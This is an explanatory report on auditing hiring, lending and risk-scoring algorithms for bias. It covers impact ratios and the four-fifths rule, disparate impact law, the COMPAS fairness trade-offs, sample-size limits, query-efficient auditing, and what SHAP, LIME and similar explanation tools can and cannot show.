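# Auditing algorithms for bias: what technical tools can and cannot show about training data and black-box decisions

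## What a bias audit measures and what access it needs

A bias audit tests a decision system against a stated standard to see whether it treats groups of people differently. These systems score how likely a job applicant is to perform well, a borrower to repay a loan, or a defendant to reoffend. Most are statistical models that a developer has fitted to records of past cases, called the training data. Members of each group usually share a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. Some auditors work for the developer, some are firms it hires, and others, such as regulators, journalists and academics, are independent of it.

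An auditor can ask whether there is a disparity between groups, what inside the system produces it, and what in the training data caused it. People often confuse these questions, but they need different evidence. To find a disparity, the auditor counts outcomes for each group. To find what produces it, the auditor needs evidence of how the model gets from an application to a score, meaning which inputs matter and how the score changes when one of them changes. Attributing the disparity to the training data requires support for a counterfactual claim, that the model would have turned out differently if the records had been different.

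### Where bias enters a hiring model

A hypothetical company wants a model to screen applicants for sales jobs. It has ten years of applications, a record of whom it hired, and the yearly ratings that managers gave each hire. The developer decides that the model should predict who would get a top rating. That decision can introduce bias before the model is trained. If managers give top ratings to people who are free for late client dinners, the model will give higher scores to applicants who are free in the evenings. A model that predicts sales figures, or who stays three years, might rank the same applicants quite differently.

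Another problem is that only the people the company hired have ratings. If it hired few women, the model has few women to learn from, and its predictions about them will be less reliable. The women in the records may also be unusual, because they got past recruiters who turned most women away. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US job discrimination law, writes more generally in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the data behind automated hiring tools does not sufficiently reflect all workers.

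The ratings may be wrong. Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that affects one group more than another. Suppose managers rated a woman's work "good" when they would have rated the same work by a man "outstanding". The model has no other measure of performance, so it learns the managers' bias as if it were a real difference between women and men. More data of the same kind won't fix this and may make it worse, because the model then learns the bias more precisely.

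Some inputs are proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. A postcode can be a proxy for race. In the sales company's files, a career break, a spell of part-time work and the name of a college are all proxies for an applicant's sex.

Once the model is in use, the company has to pick a decision threshold, the score above which an applicant gets an interview, and its recruiters have to decide how to use the scores. One recruiter may interview everyone above the threshold, while another may also interview some low scorers who remind him of himself. In the second case, an audit of the model's scores and an audit of the company's hires can reach opposite results and both be right.

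### Counting the difference

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

That number matters in American practice because of the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The sales company's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it does not fall below the threshold. If the model had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78,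 which does.

The result of this test can depend on a single applicant, so it needs statistical support. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In the example, with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in six. With 1,000 in each group, and 500 men and 400 women selected, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

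The impact ratio also depends on the threshold. If the company has only 20 interview slots, and the 20 highest scorers are 13 men and 7 women, the ratio falls to 0.54 even though no one's score has changed. The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. Under the guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole hiring process. If the final selections show no adverse impact, they usually won't expect an employer to examine the separate steps, such as a model's scoring.

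Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct. To check that, the auditor needs to know who would have done the job well. Suppose half of the men and half of the women would have.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well, selected | 40 | 36 |
| Would do well, rejected | 10 | 14 |
| Would not do well, selected | 10 | 4 |
| Would not do well, rejected | 40 | 46 |

The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the model rejects, which is 20% for men (10 of 50) and 28% for women (14 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects, which is 20% for men (10 of 50) and 8% for women (4 of 50). In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant, but in a model that predicts reoffending, a false positive hurts the person assessed, because a "positive" is a prediction of high risk.

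A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the same share turn out well whatever their group. If "selected" is treated as a score, the model is not calibrated, because 80% of the selected men would do well, against 90% of the selected women. Women therefore had to meet a higher standard, and every measure of error in the table shows this, although the model passes the four-fifths rule. The measures agree so closely because the example makes the two groups equally suitable. When the share of suitable people differs between groups, no imperfect score can satisfy all the measures at once. In practice, the company would also never learn how the 110 people it rejected would have performed, so two of the table's four rows would be blank.

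### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group and isn't sufficiently justified by the needs of the job. If the sales company's model subtracted points for being a woman, that would be disparate treatment. Subtracting points for a career break, which more women than men have taken, could be disparate impact.

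The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Supreme Court barred a power company from requiring a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, because both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that this did not matter. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. A claim now has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An impact ratio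 is evidence for only part of the first step.

How much weight it should carry is now disputed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It objects that they allow liability for effects alone, without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. On its reading, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, the employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the worker must prove that the practice alone caused the disparity. Burrows, by contrast, defends disparate impact as one of the few existing legal checks on automated hiring, because it forces the question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

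The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and the guidelines may soon be rescinded anyway. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and other agencies would continue to use the guidelines. Impact ratios will remain in use even after a rescission, because New York City's audit law, among others, relies on them. But if the Office of Legal Counsel's reading prevails, a ratio below 0.8 will prove much less by itself. Evidence of what produces the disparity will matter more, and rejected applicants will have difficulty getting it.

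### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Removing sex from the inputs does not necessarily remove bias against women. The best-known example is an internal recruiting tool at Amazon, which learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's" without needing a field marked "sex". The journalist Jeffrey Dastin described the tool in 2018, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts the case.

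The sales company would have the same problem. Suppose 30 of its 100 female applicants and 5 of its 100 male applicants have taken a career break, and the biased ratings in its records went disproportionately to women with breaks. A model trained without the sex field would still associate breaks with low ratings and give a lower score to everyone who has taken one. It would score a man and a woman with identical files the same, but it would penalize six times as many women as men. Removing career breaks as well would help only a little if part-time work, job titles and choice of college together provide the same information. Removing the sex field can even do harm. If breaks predicted poor performance among men but not among women, a model with the field could penalize breaks only for men, while a model without it would apply one averaged penalty to both.

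Deleting the protected attribute also disables one of the simpler tests. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that changes the protected features in each application to those of the privileged group, scores it again, and flags the case if the decision crosses the threshold. If the model never receives the protected attribute, this step compares each application with itself and finds nothing. The audit then calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each group, which would show the disparity, but only if the auditor knows which applicants are women.

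So the auditor often needs the very attribute the developer removed. The federal guidelines tell employers to keep records of selection outcomes by sex, race and ethnic group, and they allow agencies to infer adverse impact in some cases where an employer has kept none. Policy has begun to move away from collecting such data. On 23 July, the EEOC (2026) proposed a rule to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies give the government counts of their workforce by race and sex. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants and could never have supported an audit of one model, but they are a standard source for comparing workforces.

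### What each kind of access can answer

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its internal activity as it processes a case. Records access covers the training data, code, documentation and logs of real decisions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this last kind "outside-the-box" access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats it as separate, since an auditor can have it with or without access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access. Keeping the two separate is better because anyone can download an open model's weights without seeing its training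 data.

Black-box access is in principle enough to detect a disparity. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of different sizes between two groups, and had a second neural network estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. On a 0-to-1 scale for the gap, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was fairly large. Adding the classifier's raw scores and inner layers as inputs cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. They explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain it.

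These were toy models, and the auditor had an important advantage because the queries came from the same population on which the researchers measured the true gap. An outsider who makes up résumés does not know whether they resemble those of real applicants. To calculate the impact ratio that a company actually produced, the auditor needs records access to obtain logs of real decisions. The developer also has to answer queries honestly. In a companion experiment, Goyal and colleagues had the developer sometimes return the classifier's answer to a different input. A detector that saw only yes-or-no predictions spotted the substitutions no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved when it could see raw scores and inner layers.

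The cause of the disparity is harder to determine from outside the system. An auditor with black-box access can run a paired test, comparing the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a first name. If the scores differ, the sign affected the result for that pair, but other signs may matter even if the scores match. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in most of the models it examined on credit and judicial tasks, where a standard black-box test often showed less. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, still want black-box testing as the minimum for every audit, partly because an auditor can attribute the results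 to the system beyond dispute. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur mostly want to establish what a system does, while Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with the reasons for its behavior.

To find out what in the data caused a disparity, an auditor needs the company's records and usually the model as well. The auditor could use the records to check whether managers rated women lower for the same sales, and with the model could also retrain it on corrected ratings to see whether the gap closes. Other methods estimate the data's effect without retraining, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat the results as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause, because in large models these methods are approximate and hard for others to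 reproduce. They also point out that training data is often the most informative evidence about the origin of a fault, but it usually stays with the developer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual division of access, in which internal teams may see everything and outside researchers often work from inputs and outputs.

Software exists for each of these jobs. Explanation tools are meant to show what produced an output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs; SHAP and LIME are the best-known examples. Data-tracing tools estimate which training examples caused an output, which is called training data attribution. They often use an influence function, a formula for how the output would change if one example had more or less weight. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues,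 2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and reported interviews with 35 practitioners. It placed 126 tools in the category for measuring and explaining a model's behaviour, and 13 in the category for getting auditors access to proprietary models and data.

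## Mathematical limits on what an audit can establish

Some limits on bias audits are mathematical, so better software cannot remove them. The best known emerged in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years, counting a score above 4 as high risk. It concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, and among those who did reoffend, they were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

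Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered with a different measure, pointing out that among defendants with a high-risk score, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated across the two groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and the results support both sides' factual claims. At every cutoff of 4 or more, a high-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well in the two groups, which is the kind of equality Northpointe cited. The error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs, including at 7, which some critics had preferred. The base rate, or share of people who reoffend, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a tool whose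 high-risk scores predict reoffending equally well in both groups must have unequal error rates.

The proof needs four quantities for each group. The base rate is p. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk score, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk score. As a share of the whole group, the reoffenders with a high-risk score come to p × (1 − FNR), and the non-reoffenders with a high-risk score come to (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the non-reoffenders with a high-risk score must equal the reoffenders with one multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

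(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the base rate p can differ on the right side of the equation, and a higher p means a higher FPR. For example, two groups of 600 people could have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both.

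| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, high-risk score | 195 | 156 |
| Reoffend, low-risk score | 105 | 84 |
| Do not reoffend, high-risk score | 130 | 104 |
| Do not reoffend, low-risk score | 170 | 256 |

The false positive rate is 130/300, or about 0.43, in group A and 104/360, or about 0.29, in group B. A developer could close that gap by giving group B the same error rates as group A, but then only 50% of the people labeled high-risk in group B would reoffend, against 60% in group A. Northpointe's measure would show a bias. With the base rates from Broward County, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would still have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white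 ones.

### The choice of measure

Chouldechova's identity applies to a score with a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

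A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let y be the average score, written as a probability, of those who reoffend, and x the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If reoffenders average 0.7 in two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, people who do not reoffend will average 0.3 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. When base rates differ, x and y can both match across groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

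The same limit applies whether a person or an algorithm produces the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Even with equal base rates, a tool that meets the conditions may not be useful, because one way to meet them is to give everyone the same score.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and justify it by what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova works through a policy in which everyone with a high-risk score receives a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score adds 12 months, people in group A who do not reoffend serve on average 1.7 months more than their counterparts in group B. This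 is a good argument for ProPublica's measure when scores decide punishment. When a tool is meant to direct help to people at high risk, those it wrongly rates as low risk have the most to lose. Equal selection rates may suit hiring, where the law can require them, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

The formulas also use the recorded outcomes without correcting for errors in them. In such data, reoffending generally means a new arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, this label bias raises that group's recorded base rate and affects every measure in the dispute.

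### What small groups cost

Even with an agreed measure, an auditor may have too few people to estimate it. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% for one group and 40% for another. A common standard for a statistical test is 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no gap, and it detects a gap of the expected size in 80% of cases where there is one. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

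n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. If one of the groups makes up 4% of applicants, the auditor needs about 9,600 applicants to find 385 of its members. Using the records of everyone else, rather than a matching 385, cuts this to about 4,900, because the larger group's selection rate is then almost exact. Most employers don't get that many applicants for one job.

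Smaller gaps take much larger samples to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 people per group. Comparing error rates also takes more people, since each rate is calculated from only part of the group. In the earlier hiring example, detecting the gap between false negative rates of 28% and 20% takes about 440 suitable people of each sex, or 890 applicants of each sex if half are suitable. The auditor also needs some way of knowing who was suitable.

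With too little data, the verdict depends on what the auditor assumes at the start. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a default assumption until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the default is that the system complies, a test with 50 people in each group would miss the gap between 50% and 40% about five times in six. The company would then pass, and it would have a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Under the opposite default, the company has to supply enough data to show that the system complies.

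The rules for New York City's audit law for hiring tools call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify the hypothesis to test. Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can only reject a default assumption, so if the default is compliance, a fair tool could not be expected to produce one. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

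### Auditing with fewer queries

An auditor with black-box access can collect more data by sending more queries, but queries cost money and companies may limit them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied how few queries are enough to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates to within a margin ε. The obvious method, which requires no knowledge of how the model works, is to query it on people drawn at random from each group. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the margin takes four times as many.

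Their alternative requires the auditor to know which family of models the system belongs to, such as all models that add up weighted inputs and apply a cutoff. The auditor keeps track of every model in the family that fits the answers so far and works out the largest and smallest gaps these models would produce. The auditor then chooses the query that most narrows the possibilities in the worst case. When the largest and smallest gaps are within 2ε of each other, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint, which is off by at most ε.

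For weighted-sum models with d normally distributed inputs, Yan and Zhang proved that the number of queries needed grows with d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 inputs and a margin ε of 0.01, that means on the order of 20 queries rather than 10,000. But they also proved that for model families that are very complex relative to the required precision, no method does substantially better than random sampling in the worst case. Large neural networks belong to such families, so an auditor can count on needing fewer queries only by assuming more about the model or the data.

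These results assume that the auditor knows the family of models and the population it serves, and can trust the answers. But an owner can give auditors answers that hide a bias. Yan and Zhang address part of this problem with a stronger guarantee called manipulation-proofness, which requires the estimate to be accurate for every model in the family that would have given the same answers. Meeting it can take far more queries. In one of their examples, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, while random sampling without this guarantee needs the same small number however many inputs there are. Their best method for choosing queries is also impractical to compute in general, so they offer a randomised version that needs somewhat more queries.

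Two papers from 2026 relax different parts of this scheme. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models, for which no one can list all the models that fit the answers. The auditor trains two small stand-in models that match the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, and sends the queries on which the two disagree most. The gap is the difference between groups in how reliably the model ranks true cases above false ones. On a hate-speech classifier with a planted bias, this method took 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For an error of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452.

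That saving was observed in experiments and does not carry Yan and Zhang's guarantee. The true gap lay between the two stand-ins' estimates more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for a commercial language model that was less like the stand-ins. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the stand-in and the audited model have different architectures. The auditor also needs a pool of cases with known correct answers and group labels, which an outsider may not have.

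In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) use queries that each contain one person from every group and return only the differences between the model's decisions on them. The auditor uses these differences to learn a "bias probe", a function that predicts how the model's decisions will differ between people from different groups. If the owner is honest, the probe is wrong on at most a share ε of such comparisons, with a probability the auditor sets in advance. The number of queries needed depends on how many comparisons could each change while the others stayed the same if the owner had a different model from the same family. For small ε, the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries agree up to logarithmic factors.

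Ajarra and Basu extend the guarantee to dishonest owners, but only if the chance of a false answer to any query stays below one half, whatever has happened earlier in the audit. The auditor must also be able to find similar queries that would usually have the same true answer. The method asks several of these and takes the most common reply. A reply can be wrong because the owner falsified it or because the similar query had a different true answer. For an audit that would take 1,000 queries with an honest owner, and with a 5% chance of failure overall, their formula requires about 85 replies per query if each reply has a 25% chance of being wrong, and about 530 if that chance is 40%. The probe can also show where the disparity is concentrated, for example among applicants with certain incomes, but Ajarra and Basu warn that this does not make income the cause.

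### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

Common feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit for a score, cannot reliably show how a model would respond if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and its main theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score in a comparison population, called the baseline. It is linear if an input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects of each input. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case in question.

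The theorem also requires a sufficiently flexible family of models, such as ordinary neural networks. The baseline must include some cases outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule has to work for every model in the family, its rate of correct alarms cannot exceed its rate of false alarms.

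Suppose a hiring model uses only the length of an applicant's career break, and an applicant with a 12-month break scores 0.5, the same as the baseline average. Completeness forces the attribution to be zero. Yet the model's scores might be flat around 12 months, or they might fall steeply with every extra month. The attribution can't distinguish these cases because it depends on the score at 12 months and the baseline average, not on the slope. An auditor who reads the zero as "career breaks did not matter here" could therefore be badly wrong. Similarly, a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the input would raise the score.

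Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions can also mislead in typical cases. For one very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. The researchers also trained neural networks on standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way an input would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tests.

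The theorem does not rule out all reliable answers. Most attribution methods recover linear models correctly. For extremely small changes to an input, the gradient, which is the slope of the output at that point, shows whether the model is sensitive to that input. For larger changes, the auditor can vary the input, query the model many times and observe how the output changes. The proof concerns inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it covers the length of a career break but does not directly cover a yes-or-no field for sex. It shows that a SHAP value alone cannot establish how the model behaves nearby, but not that any particular SHAP value is misleading.

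### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Even exact knowledge of how one model behaves applies only to that model. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied what they call predictive multiplicity, where several models for the same prediction problem are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. In their small example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25 according to two yes-or-no inputs. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one "yes" and negative for everyone else. No weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff can get all four groups right, but four different models of this kind each get all but one group right, and each fails on a different group. All four are 75% accurate, any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model the developer chooses.

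Models with nearly equal accuracy also disagree about many people in real data. Marx and colleagues fitted simple linear models to ProPublica's COMPAS dataset and found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one. They also proved that the share of people on whom any one of these models disagrees with the best one is at most the margin plus twice the best model's error rate, so a less accurate best model leaves more room for disagreement.

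Two models can make identical yes-or-no predictions and still give the same person very different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and a competing model at 40.0%. A judge who saw the higher estimate might well treat that person differently from one who saw the lower.

Group statistics can stay the same while the individuals behind them change, so an acceptable impact ratio does not show that there was a good reason to reject a particular applicant. Models trained on the same data can also differ in fairness as well as in their individual predictions, as Cen and Alur note, so an audit of last year's model may not hold for a retrained version. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity may exist, and a worker could use it as the alternative needed to win a disparate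 impact claim. Searching for one usually requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

### How much access is enough

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because of multiplicity. The training data, the training procedure and the model's general design are all compatible with many different final models, so none of them can establish how the finished one behaves. Testing the finished model avoids that problem. It can also be done before release, exposes few trade secrets, and allows the same test to be used on systems with different designs. For an audit of selection rates like New York's, they doubt the auditor needs more than black-box access, provided the test cases have the right distribution.

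Casper and colleagues argue that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its outputs alone. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and those guesses bias the results. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of any filters around it, and learns little about how to repair a fault. White-box access allows an auditor to study the model's internal mechanisms, and access to data and documentation makes it possible to trace a problem to a decision the developer made.

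The mathematics mostly supports Cen and Alur on measuring a disparity. Yan and Zhang's guarantees require only querying the model and seeing its answers. But the auditor must also know the population and be able to trust the answers, and black-box access provides neither. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Later in the same paper, they list confirming this match as a concern an auditor may still have.

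Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on finding a cause, although more access does not help if the method is poor. Integrated Gradients normally requires white-box access but falls under the same impossibility theorem as SHAP, while the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can be sent without it. White-box access is most valuable when the auditor uses it to change something inside the model and measure the effect on its decisions. The auditor also needs the company's records to confirm that the model under test is the one that made the decisions being audited.

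## Experiments that test explanation tools on a known bias

An impossibility theorem shows that an explanation tool can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. To study that, researchers plant a bias by training a model to rely on an irrelevant feature. They confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether the tool identifies that feature. Most of these experiments use photographs or X-rays because it is easy to add a mark to an image. The results may not carry over exactly to job applications or loan files.

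### How the tools compute an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one decision by imitating the model on similar cases. For a rejected job application, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and records the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the words present to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each copy has a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance. The sum is limited to a few words, perhaps ten, and their coefficients are the explanation. Each coefficient estimates how the score for this application would change if that word were missing. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels.

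Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which asks how much each input contributed to the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. It starts from the average and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players:

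φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders of the M inputs. S is the set of inputs that come before input i in an order, and v(S) is a person's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Saliency maps show which pixels an image model is most sensitive to. The basic version calculates the gradient, or slope, of the model's score with respect to each pixel and draws the results as a heat map. This normally requires white-box access. Several variants produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer to mark broad regions.

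A partial dependence plot describes a model's behaviour across a whole set of cases. To plot the effect of experience, an auditor takes a set of applications, sets everyone's experience to one year, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the model's scores. Repeating this for two years, three years and so on gives a curve of the average score against experience. An individual conditional expectation plot draws the same curve separately for each applicant.

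A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Software finds the change by searching for the most similar case on the other side of the decision threshold. The explanation can be true and still hide a bias. A rejected woman might learn that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, but not that a man with her record would have got one.

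### What a Shapley value credits

To calculate v(S), SHAP must fill in the inputs not yet known. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who match the known inputs. When inputs are correlated, the two can give very different results.

Suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5. The first, x1, is 1 for applicants who have never taken a career break. The second, x2, is 1 for men. In this data every woman has taken a break and no man has, so x2 always equals x1. The model simply returns x1. For a man with no break, the expected scores are:

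| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, revealing x1 raises the expected score by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and revealing x2 never changes it, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first raises the score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25.

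Neither the interventional nor the conditional value for sex settles whether the model discriminates. The model selects every man and no woman, so its impact ratio is 0. The interventional value of 0 correctly shows that changing the sex field alone would not affect the score. The conditional value of 0.25 reflects the link between sex and career breaks, but a model that returned x2 and ignored breaks would get the same conditional values. Neither value shows whether the job justifies penalising career breaks.

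Researchers disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional version. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through nearly the same example and concludes that the conditional version can mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose and another that rejects it for risk management because it tests the model on implausible combinations of inputs.

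Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. In a test on loan data, they set the inputs each version ranked highest to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the true causes. They also showed that the conditional version can give credit to an input the model never receives, as it did with body mass index in a model of mortality. They suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on an excluded protected attribute, though they concede that checking correlations would also work. The interventional version is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses the sex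 field itself.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, assumes in practice that inputs are independent, so it behaves like the interventional version. A protected attribute can therefore have a low SHAP value even when there is a large disparity between groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026) gives an example from the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of another. The likely reason is that other inputs acted as proxies for race. These figures describe a network that the tool itself trains, so they might differ for a model that a company uses.

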